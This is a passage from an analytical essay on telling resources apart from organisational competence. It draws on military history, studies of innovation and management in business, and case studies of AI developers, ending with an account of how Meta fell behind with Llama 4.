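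Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a rough measure of what remains. For example, a country of 100 million people who each produce $1,000 a year has a higher GDP than a country of 20 million who each produce $4,000 ($100 billion to $80 billion), but the second is 3.2 times as powerful on his measure. He found that this measure identified the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP or the combined index did, though it was still wrong in many cases.

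A better measure of resources can also make an apparent advantage in organisation disappear. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) describes earlier work by Beckley on the claim that democracies and Western countries fight better. Once he held GDP per person constant, neither democracy nor culture explained differences in military power. They had seemed important because democratic and Western countries tend to be richer, with better technology, better infrastructure and more educated people. America's defeat in Vietnam is the obvious exception.

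### Dupuy's combat effectiveness ratio

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure quality one battle at a time. Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, a study for the Pentagon, set out his method as equations. Each side has a combat power

P = S × F × Q.

S is the strength of a side's troops and weapons, F covers circumstances such as terrain, weather, surprise and fortifications, and Q is the quality of the troops. Analysts can calculate S and F from records, but they cannot observe Q directly. Dupuy therefore estimated the ratio of the two sides' combat power from the battle's result, which he scored on casualties, ground gained and how well each side carried out its mission. He then divided this ratio by the one predicted from S and F to get the ratio of the two Qs, which he called relative combat effectiveness.

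In an invented battle, German defenders have a strength of 60 and Allied attackers have 100. The defenders' position multiplies their strength by 1.5, to 90. The predicted ratio of German to Allied strength is therefore 0.9, so the attackers should have a slight advantage. If the Germans do better than predicted and the result corresponds to a ratio of 1.08, their relative combat effectiveness is 1.08 / 0.9, or 1.2.

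Hartley and colleagues applied the method to 56 battles and smaller engagements from the two world wars, nine or ten for each pair of opponents. These are the average ratios, where a figure above 1 means that the Germans were more effective:

| Germany's opponent | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| United Kingdom | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| Russia or the Soviet Union | 3.15 | 2.85 |

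Dupuy also found a German advantage when he compared casualties alone. In a passage quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020), he wrote that German soldiers inflicted casualties on British and American troops at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered. He said this was true in attack and defence, with and without superior numbers, and in victory and defeat.

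Averaging the ratios slightly favours the Germans. If they were twice as effective as their enemies in one battle and half as effective in the next, the two sides would be equal overall, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. This bias could account for part of a ratio of 1.23, but it could not explain a ratio of 3.

### What else the ratio contains

Dupuy's ratio is a residual, like the developer effects in the regression on language models, so it includes any error in the prediction. In the invented battle, suppose the historian overcounted the German guns and the true strength was 50 instead of 60. The effectiveness ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.44. If the strength was right but the defensive position was worth 1.8 instead of 1.5, the ratio falls to 1, and the position explains all of the apparent German advantage.

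Errors of this kind affected the real data. In a 1997 article, the historian Niklas Zetterling checked the data on the battles in Italy that had supplied much of the evidence for German superiority. For three engagements near Salerno in September 1943, the database added 100 heavy guns and rocket launchers to a German division's own artillery. German archives showed only one separate rocket-launcher battalion south of Rome at the time, and one battalion of heavy guns that belonged to another division's artillery. Across the engagements he could check, Zetterling found that the database listed about twice as much German artillery as was present. Correcting this would make the Germans look even more effective.

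Christopher Lawrence, who now directs the institute, replied that the casualty figures were wrong in the other direction. German reports left out lightly wounded men who returned to duty from their division's aid station, while British and American reports included them. He estimated that the German figures would have to be raised by 20% to 25% to be comparable. Casualties are only one part of the result, so the effect on the ratio would be smaller than 20% to 25%.

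The two men agreed that the score for carrying out the mission was also doubtful. The American 36th Division's failure to cross the Rapido river in Italy may have shown only that its orders were unrealistic. The failure would count in the model as poor fighting by the division, even if headquarters made the mistake.

Supplies are another possible source of error. In July 1944, American 155-millimetre howitzers in Normandy each fired about 28 rounds a day, while a German study based on fighting in Russia gave a figure of 12 to 15 for the closest German equivalent. A model that counts guns treats the two as roughly equal. If the extra shells made much difference, the model overstates the Germans' usable resources and therefore understates how good their troops were.

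Lawrence later compared the statistics of dozens of division-level battles directly, without the model, because critics could reject a conclusion based on the model by rejecting the model itself, as he explains in the Dupuy Institute's *Response 2 (Performance of Armies)* (2018). He still found differences between the armies. He also warns that such comparisons work only for armies that fought each other. Ranking armies from different wars would require assuming, for example, that American troops in the Second World War were as effective as Israeli troops in 1973.

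To find out where differences in quality came from, Hartley and colleagues compared the ratios with 33 facts about each society. Industrialisation had the closest relationship, which fits Beckley's view that wealth explains much of what looks like military skill. But they had only eight average ratios, two of which were for Germany against itself and set to 1. With 33 candidates, including the number of pigs per person, some would probably match by chance.

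### How forces fight

Dupuy's ratio can show that one army did better than predicted, but not what it did differently. The political scientist Stephen Biddle tried to explain such differences in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that standard measures of national resources had predicted twentieth-century military results no better than coin tosses, and that much of what they left out was how armies used their forces.

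By about 1900, weapons had become so deadly that troops who moved in the open could not survive for long. According to Biddle, the armies that succeeded had learned to avoid enemy fire with a set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire at the enemy to stop them from shooting back. Tanks, infantry and artillery protect one another. Defenders hide, arrange their positions many miles deep and hold back reserves to send wherever the attack comes. These methods are difficult to learn, and some well-armed armies have not learned them. In Biddle's theory, superior numbers and technology are most useful against an enemy who has not mastered the system.

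He tested this with case studies, statistics on wars and battles, and a computer simulation. For the case studies, he picked battles where his theory and a count of resources predicted different results. One was Operation Goodwood, a British attack near Caen in Normandy in July 1944.

The British had three armoured divisions for the attack, far more tanks than the Germans, and almost complete control of the air. On the morning of 18 July, more than 2,000 bombers struck the German positions. Judging by resources, the British should have broken through.

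The bombing stunned the German front line, and the leading British tanks advanced several miles that morning. But the German defences were about ten miles deep, with guns on a ridge behind the front and tanks in reserve. The British tanks reached the ridge without enough support. Much of their infantry was clearing villages behind them, and most of the artillery was still across the Orne river, near the limit of its range. The divisions following the leading tanks were stuck in traffic at the bridges and at the gaps in a British minefield. German guns and tanks stopped the attack. By 20 July, the British had gained about seven miles and had roughly 250 to 500 tanks knocked out, many of which they later repaired.

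Biddle argues that this happened because the Germans used the modern system in defence and the British did not use it in attack. He contrasts this with the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through on the Somme although the Germans had only a small numerical advantage on the Western Front as a whole. In that offensive, the attackers used the modern system and the British defenders did not.

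Goodwood supports the theory, but its outcome has other explanations. The narrow bridgehead east of the Orne would have made it hard for any army to bring up infantry and artillery together. Historians also disagree about the aim of the attack. The British commander, Bernard Montgomery, later said he had intended mainly to tie down German armour. If so, the operation partly succeeded, because much of that armour was still in the east when the Americans broke out in the west a week later. The battle is a clear failure only if the aim was a breakthrough, which some of his superiors had expected.

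The simulation allowed Biddle to change the methods while keeping the weapons the same. He used the Battle of 73 Easting, where an American armoured force destroyed much of an Iraqi brigade in February 1991 with very few losses. Iraqi crews had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, and had posted too few lookouts to warn of the attack. When he corrected such mistakes in the simulation, American losses rose sharply, even with all their advanced equipment. Changing the technology also made a large difference. He concluded that the actual result came from the combination of superior technology and Iraqi mistakes.

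The statistical evidence is less direct. Large data sets seldom record how troops moved or hid, so Biddle had to use proxies. One of his data sets also grew out of battle records that Dupuy's organisation had compiled, so errors in those records could affect both men's conclusions.

### Finding the task that failed

A disappointing result can come from many parts of an organisation. In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch object to blaming a single incompetent commander. They first ask exactly what the failure was, then which critical tasks nobody carried out properly. They trace each task through the levels of command, from national leaders down to the troops, to find who could have done it and what prevented them.

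They also distinguish between kinds of failure. An organisation fails to learn when it ignores available lessons, fails to anticipate when it does not prepare for something it could have foreseen, and fails to adapt when it cannot respond to events as they happen. Their main example of failing to anticipate is Israel's unreadiness for the Egyptian attack in October 1973, and their example of failing to adapt is the British landing at Suvla Bay in 1915.

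Their example of failing to learn is the American campaign against German submarines, or U-boats, in 1942. The U-boats reached the American east coast in January, a month after the United States entered the war. Only a few operated there at any time, but in about six months they sank nearly 400 ships off the coast and in the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean.

Britain had been fighting U-boats for more than two years and had shared much of what it knew. The British had found that merchant ships were safer in convoys, even weakly escorted ones, than sailing alone. They had also set up a tracking room in London, where staff combined decoded messages, sightings and radio bearings to estimate each U-boat's position. The staff could then warn convoys and send them along safer routes.

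The United States Navy adopted British equipment more readily than British organisation. Sorting the main problems by task and level, as Cohen and Gooch recommend, gives roughly this picture:

| Task | Problem in early 1942 | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting merchant ships | The Navy thought weakly escorted convoys were worse than none and ran no full coastal convoys until May | Naval high command |
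| Tracking U-boats | No central office combined the information and passed it on quickly | Naval high command |
| Using aircraft | The Army controlled most land-based aircraft, and the naval commander on the coast could not give them orders until late March | Between the Army and the Navy |
| Hiding ships at night | Lights on shore showed up ships against the coast for months | Military and civil authorities |

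Solving most of these problems required bringing together information, ships and aircraft that belonged to different commands, which a captain could not do, however aggressive he was. In May 1943, the Navy created an organisation to do this, the Tenth Fleet, which had a small headquarters staff and no ships of its own. According to Cohen and Gooch, the Navy sank 36 U-boats in the 18 months before the Tenth Fleet was created (2 a month) and 75 in the six months after (12.5 a month).

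Resources explain part of both the failure and the recovery. In early 1942 the Navy was fighting in two oceans and short of small escort ships, so Britain lent it two dozen armed trawlers. Historians still argue about whether Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the Navy, could have spared destroyers for the coast. By the middle of 1943, the Navy had many more escorts, along with small aircraft carriers, better radar and more decoded German messages. The sixfold increase therefore can't all be due to the Tenth Fleet.

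The case that poor organisation was at fault is stronger for the tasks that needed few ships. Turning off lights, setting up a tracking room and putting aircraft under one commander were all possible in January 1942. In April, Rodger Winn, who ran the British tracking room, travelled to Washington and persuaded the US Navy to set up its own. The Navy already had the necessary people and information, but had not brought them together.

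### Four tests for other organisations

These methods suggest four tests that also apply outside war, including to AI developers.

The analyst should write down what the available resources ought to achieve, with a range of error, before knowing the result. Dupuy's method does this only partly. Its predictions come from fixed rules, but he developed the rules using battles whose results he already knew.

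People find it hard to ignore an outcome they already know. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%, even though he asked them to judge from the rest of the account. A historian who knows that Goodwood failed will find the traffic jams at the bridges more significant than a planner might have on 17 July. If nobody made a forecast at the time, documents from before the event are the best substitute, since they show what people knew and expected.

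One method is to compare units with equal resources. If two units have the same equipment, numbers and circumstances but very different results, resources are a less likely explanation. Deciding what to count is difficult. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks. The two forces were not equal in everything that mattered, because most German tanks had radios and many French ones did not. The missing radios were a difference in resources, but the decision to build tanks without them was a matter of organisation.

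Beckley's work on democracy and wealth shows how a resource left out of a comparison can be mistaken for skill. The comparison is therefore most convincing when the side that did better had less of every resource that seems relevant.

**Historians can look for a change in results without a change in resources.** Comparing an organisation with its own past avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between rivals. If results improve soon after a reorganisation while staff, equipment and opponents stay much the same, the reorganisation probably helped. Such cases are rare, as the Tenth Fleet illustrates, because organisations in trouble tend to get new leaders and more resources at the same time.

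Opponents change too. The German ratio against the Americans rose from 0.49 in the First World War to 1.23 in the Second. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the first figure was low because the American battles began in June 1918, when German troops were exhausted and expected to lose. The rise may therefore reflect the German army's condition in 1918 more than any later improvement.

An explanation of a military failure is more informative if it names the task that failed, the people who could have done it, the information they had and what they did instead, because vague explanations such as "poor leadership" or "bad culture" fit almost any failure. A specific explanation can also be proved wrong. If the Navy had run a good tracking room from January 1942 and ships had still sunk at the same rate, the lack of one could not have been an important cause. Naming the task also lets historians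 distinguish a fault in the unit from a fault in its orders, which Dupuy's mission score could not do at the Rapido.

Case selection weakens the fourth test, because Cohen and Gooch studied only failures. Some victorious armies surely also had commands that did not share information, but their historians had less reason to write about it. To know whether a fault usually leads to failure, researchers must also look for it in successful organisations.

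Luck is hard to rule out when there are few cases. Suppose ten armies are equally good and each has an even chance of beating its forecast in any battle. After three battles, the chance that a particular army has beaten its forecast every time is one in eight, but the chance that at least one of the ten has done so is about 74%. A historian who picked out that army afterwards could easily find something in its training or command that seemed to explain its record.

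## How business historians separate resources from organisation

Firms leave better records than armies. They keep accounts of what they spend and sell, and dozens of them may compete in the same market for decades. A researcher can therefore estimate what firms usually achieve with a given budget before judging any one of them.

### Estimating the best possible output

An ordinary regression compares a firm with the average firm that has the same inputs. Economists who want to measure waste compare it with the production frontier, the most that any firm could produce from those inputs. (The term has nothing to do with frontier developers.) A firm may fall short because it is inefficient, or because of bad luck and errors in the data. In 1977, Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt, and independently Meeusen and van den Broeck, published a method for separating the two, stochastic frontier analysis.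 Its simplest equation is

ln(y) = β₀ + β × ln(x) + v − u.

Here y is output and x is the input, such as a research budget. The noise v can raise or lower output, but inefficiency u can only lower it, so u is never negative. The firm's efficiency is e^(−u).

Researchers observe only the combined v − u for each firm, where v is noise and u is inefficiency. They separate the two by comparing the results of all the firms. Noise scatters firms evenly above and below the frontier, but inefficiency only moves them down, some of them a long way. The more lopsided the scatter, the more of it researchers attribute to inefficiency.

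This invented example uses three firms from a large industry where the frontier is 10 × √x. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Inefficiency follows the right half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Firm | Research budget | Output at the frontier | Actual output | Estimated efficiency | Estimated effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 105 | 89% | +19% |
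| B | 100 | 100 | 80 | 81% | −2% |
| C | 400 | 200 | 120 | 70% | −14% |

Firm C produces the most and is the least efficient. Its output is 60% of what the frontier allows, but the method attributes part of the shortfall to bad luck (0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60). Firm A is above the frontier, which only luck can explain, so the method treats it as probably both very lucky and somewhat inefficient.

These estimates depend heavily on the amount of noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, the efficiencies would be 83%, 80% and 76%, and the difference between A and C would shrink from 19 percentage points to 7.

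A handful of AI developers is too few for this method. Even the simplest version has to estimate β₀, β and the spreads of noise and inefficiency, and it estimates the two spreads from how lopsided the scatter is. With the spreads in the example, the scatter would by chance be lopsided in the wrong direction roughly one time in three with ten firms, and about one time in ten with a hundred. When that happens, the standard calculation gives an estimate of zero inefficiency for every firm. Researchers can add more years of data for each firm, but this helps only if the firm's efficiency stays fairly constant, which seems unlikely for companies that have grown and reorganised this quickly.

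Errors in the inputs also matter more when there are few firms to average over. If firm C really had a budget of 200, half the recorded amount, the frontier output would be 141 and C would have reached 85% of it instead of 60%. Outsiders' estimates of AI developers' research compute could easily be that far off.

Another method, data envelopment analysis, draws the frontier through the best firms in the sample and ignores noise. It works even less well here. If output can grow in proportion to the budget, firm C should have matched the output of four copies of firm A, so its efficiency is only 29%. Otherwise, C has no competitor of its own size for comparison, and the method rates it fully efficient.

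### Underinvestment and incompetence

Even a good estimate of inefficiency does not show what the firm did wrong. When an established firm loses to a newcomer with a new technology, it may have decided not to spend much on that technology, or it may have spent plenty and got little for it. The result of a research programme is

research spending × result per dollar,

and a firm can fail through either factor. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, measured both in one industry.

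Economists mostly explained such failures by incentives. Suppose an established firm earns 100 a year as the only seller. If a newcomer brings out a modest improvement, the two share the market and earn 40 each. The established firm stands to lose 60 and the newcomer to gain 40, so the established firm should spend more on research. If the innovation instead makes the old product worthless and earns its owner 150, a newcomer gains all 150. An established firm whose old product is still selling well gains only 50 by replacing it, so the newcomer should spend more.

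Organisational theorists thought established firms failed because their habits and knowledge no longer fitted the technology. Both theories predict that newcomers will win when an innovation is radical, so counting winners cannot distinguish between them.

Economists call an innovation radical if it makes the old product uncompetitive, while organisational theorists call it radical if it makes the firm's existing knowledge much less useful. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, the industry Henderson studied had a series of innovations that were all incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical for the organisations that had to develop them. If incentives alone mattered, established firms should have spent more than newcomers on all of these innovations and got just as much for each dollar as newcomers did.

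The industry made photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer a circuit's pattern to a silicon wafer by shining light through a patterned mask onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Henderson seems to have used the same data as Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990). They had collected the research cost and sales revenue of every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and had interviewed more than a hundred people, including senior designers and marketing executives. They then sent each firm's history to people who knew the firm well and asked for corrections.

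Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit innovations that were radical for the organisation, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. So they failed partly through incompetence, in the sense that they got less from each dollar they spent on research.

Henderson also found that the two factors were connected. In a passage quoted by Wu, Wan and Levinthal, she writes that established firms seem to have expected their research on such innovations to be less productive, and so invested no more in them than newcomers did, although the economic theory predicted that they would invest more. A firm might therefore spend little because it correctly expects its research to be less productive, while an outsider who sees only the spending might conclude that it has misjudged the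 technology's importance.

### What incompetence looked like

Henderson and Clark describe four changes of technology in which the components stayed largely the same but had to work together in a new way. They call this architectural innovation. Each time, a different firm took the lead, although the established firms had nearly always invested heavily in the new machines. The shares below are of all sales of each type of machine up to 1986:

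| New machine | Firm that took the lead | Its share | Share won by a leading maker of the previous type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | GCA, 12% |

(The figures for the last row are less certain, because those machines had only recently come onto the market.)

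Kasper Instruments shows most clearly how this could happen. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. Its good designers had reduced the smallest pattern their machines could print from 15 microns to 5 in five years. But contact can damage both the mask and the wafer, so that year Kasper brought out a machine that could also hold them slightly apart.

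In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up. In a proximity aligner, it must also hold them exactly parallel at a precise distance during exposure, and how well it does this depends on how it fits with the rest of the machine. Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of the contact aligner and modified the mechanism only slightly. Customers rarely used the proximity setting because it did not work well.

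When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors in how they processed the wafers, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon released a much better proximity aligner, a Kasper team examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. The team had judged it by the criteria for contact aligners and overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

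GCA later made the same mistake, dismissing Nikon's stepper as a copy. Even after GCA recognised the threat, its engineers struggled to understand why Nikon's machine was better. Nikon had improved how the components interacted, but GCA's engineers worked in departments organised by component, and few were responsible for those interactions. More money for each department would probably have produced better components without solving the problem.

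This explanation passes the test because it names the task that failed and the people who could have done it. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the firms collapsed. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top managers several times in the late 1970s. The interviews also took place in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew which machines had won. Henderson's measurement of productivity is important because spending and sales figures are less vulnerable to faulty memory. But sales also depend on marketing and service, so a low return per research dollar doesn't prove that the engineering was at fault.

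### Rigid resources and rigid routines

Clark Gilbert found a similar distinction in a 2005 study of how eight American newspapers responded to the internet. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* defines his term "resource rigidity" as a failure to change what the organisation invests in, and "routine rigidity" as a failure to change the processes that use those resources. A newspaper that would not pay for a website showed resource rigidity, while one that paid for a large website but filled it with articles from the printed paper showed routine rigidity.

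Gilbert found that a strong sense of threat reduced resource rigidity but increased routine rigidity. Frightened managers funded online publishing even though their advertisers and profits were still mostly in print. But according to Managing Research Library's *organizational inertia*, the same fear led them to concentrate authority at the top and allow less experimentation, so the people with the most experience in print decided how to spend the money.

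If this pattern is general, an outsider can infer very little from a sudden large increase in spending about whether an organisation has adapted. The increase may even come when the organisation is least willing to try different ways of working. Gilbert had good evidence of how the mechanism worked in the eight newspapers, but much weaker evidence of how common it is, because the sample was small and the finding came from detailed case studies rather than an experiment.

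### Incentives and ability in disk drives

The history of hard disk drives points more to incentives. In the 1980s, most desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives. In the 1990s, 3.5-inch drives replaced them, and firms that made only the older type disappeared. Many established makers had been slower than newcomers to bring out the smaller drives, which looks like another case of organisations failing to adapt.

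*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured how three factors affected established makers' delay in launching new drives. The first is cannibalisation. If a new drive would earn 50 but reduce profits from the old drive by 30, an established maker gains only 20, while a newcomer gains the full 50. The second is pre-emption, which may lead an established maker to launch early to discourage newcomers. The third is the cost of developing and launching the new drive, which could be higher for established firms if their organisations are rigid, or lower if their experience helps.

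A firm's accounts don't show these three quantities, so Igami built a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998. In his 2011 draft, he first estimated from sales how readily customers switched between the two types of drive. He then calculated the profits each firm could expect with different numbers of competitors. Finally, he looked for the launch costs that made the firms' actual decisions most likely, assuming they weighed future profits sensibly. If established makers launched new drives even when the expected profit was small, for example, their launch costs must have been low.

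He estimated that established makers had a substantial cost advantage over newcomers and strong reasons to pre-empt them. They were slow mainly because of cannibalisation, which explains at least 57% of the innovation gap between the two groups. He got such figures by simulating the industry again with firms that ignored one of the incentives. In his 2011 and 2013 drafts the figure was 51%, but his main conclusion was the same.

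Igami suggests that researchers may have mistaken much of this effect for organisational inertia. A company that delays a new product to protect sales of its old one can look complacent from outside, even though the delay is deliberate. Reorganising the company would not help unless it also changed the incentive, for instance by giving the new product to a separate unit that does not lose money when sales of the old product fall.

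I don't think this contradicts Henderson's finding. Igami's model estimates a firm's ability from its decision to launch, so it cannot measure how good the product was. Kasper launched a machine with a proximity setting in 1973, years before proximity aligners came into wide use. It would have looked like a quick and capable innovator if judged only by its launch date.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Inertia and Incentives*, a later paper by Sarah Kaplan and Henderson, objects to studying them separately. Economists who blame a failure on bad incentives still have to explain why the organisation found those incentives so hard to change.

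### Experiments on management

All these studies infer the quality of an organisation from what happened to it. In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen tried to measure management directly. Their interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, including how it tracked production, set targets and dealt with poor performers.

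The interviewers did not know how well the firm was doing financially, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored. The questions were open, so a manager had to describe what happened when a machine broke down instead of saying whether the plant was well run. To check the scores, a second interviewer spoke to a different manager at 64 of the firms, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.73. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, grew faster and were less likely to go bankrupt.

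Such a correlation could arise because successful firms can afford better managers. Bloom and four colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, published as *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They approached 66 textile firms near Mumbai, and 17 agreed to take part. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at plants in all 17. They stayed another four months at 11 randomly chosen firms to help introduce 38 standard practices, including regular maintenance, records of every defect and a system for tracking yarn. The other six firms received only the diagnosis.

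Productivity in the plants that received the full treatment rose by 17% in the first year, compared with the control plants. The treated plants also made fewer defective products and kept less stock. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more new plants than the control firms. The consultants had brought in few new machines or workers, so most of the gain must have come from using existing resources better.

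Many owners had not adopted the practices earlier because they had never heard of them or did not believe the practices would be profitable. Their incompetence differed from Kasper's because they lacked knowledge that was common elsewhere. When Bloom and three of the same colleagues returned about eight years after the trial, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a change of manager. The treated plants were still better managed than the control plants.

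The trial is strong evidence that management can cause differences in output, but the 17% cannot be applied to an AI developer. Some plants had defective cloth piling up and yarn that nobody could find, and the consultants already knew how to solve those problems. No comparable list of proven practices exists for inventing a better training method. The firms in the trial had also all volunteered, so they may have been more willing to change than most.

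### Survivors, halos and luck

Historians can rarely rely on experiments. They start with firms whose fates they know, which can mislead them even if every fact they collect is correct.

One danger is survivor bias, which comes from studying only surviving firms. Marketing researchers once believed that the first firm in a new market usually kept a large share, about 30% on average. Much of their evidence came from surveys in which managers of existing businesses reported whether their firm had been one of the pioneers. These surveys left out pioneers that had failed and sometimes counted successful latecomers as pioneers. For example, people often credit Procter & Gamble's Pampers with creating the market for disposable nappies, but Chux had been on sale for decades before.

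In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used newspapers, magazines and other records from the time to find the actual pioneers in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of the pioneers had failed, and that the pioneers' average market share was 10%. Firms that led the market early in its growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. If the 10% average counts failed pioneers as zero, the survivors averaged about 19%, and a researcher who looked only at survivors would have nearly doubled the apparent benefit of being first.

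Golder and Tellis used old articles instead of surviving firms' accounts of themselves, but such articles can have another bias, the halo effect. People who know that an organisation succeeded tend to rate everything else about it more highly. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had small groups of students estimate a company's future sales and earnings. He then told some groups they had done well and others they had done badly, regardless of their actual results. Students who were told they had done well described their groups as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change.

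Phil Rosenzweig shows in *The Halo Effect* (2007) that the same thing happens in business journalism. In 2000, when Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, magazines praised its attention to customers and its skill at absorbing the firms it bought. A year later, after its share price had collapsed, they described it as careless with customers and undisciplined in its acquisitions, though the company had probably not changed that much.

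Interviews with former employees and management surveys that ask people to rate their company's culture have the same weakness. Bloom and Van Reenen reduced the problem by not telling interviewers the companies' financial results and by asking about specific practices. Documents written before the outcome avoid the problem. For example, GCA's organisation chart would have shown the same departments if its stepper had beaten Nikon's.

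Luck can mislead even a researcher who includes every failed firm and avoids opinions. Suppose 32 firms are equally good, and each has an even chance of beating its industry's average in any year. The probability that a given firm beats the average five years in a row is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, so on average one of the 32 will do so by chance.

A winning streak is not strong evidence that a firm is better than the others, even when some firms are. If four of the 32 firms have a 60% chance of winning each year, each has a 7.8% chance of five straight wins, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary firm. But there are 28 ordinary firms, so a firm with a perfect record would still be ordinary about three times out of four.

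A firm that did well last year is more likely than others to do well this year, so real profits are not quite like coin tosses. Andrew Henderson (not the Henderson who studied photolithography), Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed took this into account in a 2012 study of American public companies from 1965 to 2008. They ranked companies each year by return on assets and calculated how often companies moved between ranks. They then used these probabilities to simulate many company histories without any lasting differences in quality. The simulations showed how many years a company would have to spend near the top before luck became an unlikely explanation.

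They found more companies with sustained high performance than luck alone would produce, so some companies probably did have a lasting advantage. But when they applied a similar test to nearly 300 companies that popular business books had held up as examples, luck could explain most of the companies' records. The books had explained in detail what made these companies great, often without first showing that their performance was more than luck.

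## Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek as test cases

Observers often credit or blame management for how Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek have performed. Meta had money and chips but fell behind. Google invented the design behind modern language models but then trailed a much smaller company. xAI built one of the largest clusters but did not produce the best model. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI with far less compute. Each became an example because its results were surprising, so luck and timing may explain part of its record, as they did for many companies featured in popular business books.

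### Meta

Meta had enough chips to compete. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would have the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. That was more than OpenAI was estimated to have at that date, although Meta used many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. The largest version of its Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, was about five months behind the frontier. A forecaster then would probably have expected Llama 4 to be at least as close.

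According to UDN's *Meta執行長祖克柏坦承先前錯誤 轉攻AI代理*, Zuckerberg said his worst moment came after the release of Llama 4, when he discovered that Meta was not on the path he had thought it was on. He blamed himself for giving the team the wrong structure.

Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. Lockwood lists Behemoth with 288 billion active weights and more than 30 trillion training tokens, so its training would have taken at least

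6 × 288 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 40% more than the largest Llama 3 model took. At the speed Meta reported, the 32,000 chips it used would have needed about seven weeks, so a shortage of chips for the final run is an unlikely explanation.

The released models disappointed people outside Meta, and the published scores worsened the reaction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder, he said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

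Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave the most specific explanation from a named executive of how Meta fell behind, in a July interview for *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said that a developer normally has some people improving the current model while others explore new approaches, but Meta had put all its future ideas into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it started on Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning and on mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts.

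Other accounts describe a rushed attempt to make up for this. Siegler quotes press reports that Meta had planned a dense design for Llama 4 but switched to mixture-of-experts, partly because of DeepSeek's success and against the wishes of some staff. Windows Central reports that LeCun also blamed Zuckerberg for pushing the team to work too fast.

In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) believe one cause of Behemoth's problems was that Meta divided long texts into fixed blocks in most attention layers to save memory. In those layers, the first token of each block could not attend to the text before it, which seriously handicaps a model when its reasoning spans several blocks. Meta apparently lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem. Patel and colleagues also report that Meta added some design choices without first trying them separately in smaller runs.

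Two changes during the run caused further trouble. The original design selected tokens for each part of the network to process. This spreads the work evenly in training, when there may be 128,000 tokens to select from, but works badly when the model writes its answer one token at a time. Meta switched to selecting parts of the network for each token, and the resulting model was worse than one that had used this method from the start. Meta also replaced public collections of web pages with pages it had gathered itself, then struggled to clean them and remove duplicates. According to Patel and colleagues, several groups wanted to take the research in different directions, and nobody in charge decided between them.

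This account names the tasks that failed, but it relies on unnamed sources and the writers' own judgement. Some of the same faults occurred at OpenAI, a more successful developer. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI found that a private set of test code contained passages copied from public code, so the model had seemed to be getting better at new problems when it was partly repeating code it had memorised. Technical mistakes during a large training run are therefore weak evidence of bad management. Bosworth's claim about abandoned research is more useful because it could explain why Meta was behind on several methods at once.

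Meta may also have had different aims. After Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that benchmarks were easy to game and that Meta would "index primarily on the products" (Willison 2025). The company told investors that spring that most of its capital spending supported its core business. Patel and colleagues suggest that Meta, with its profitable advertising, did not need to win at chatbots the way OpenAI did.

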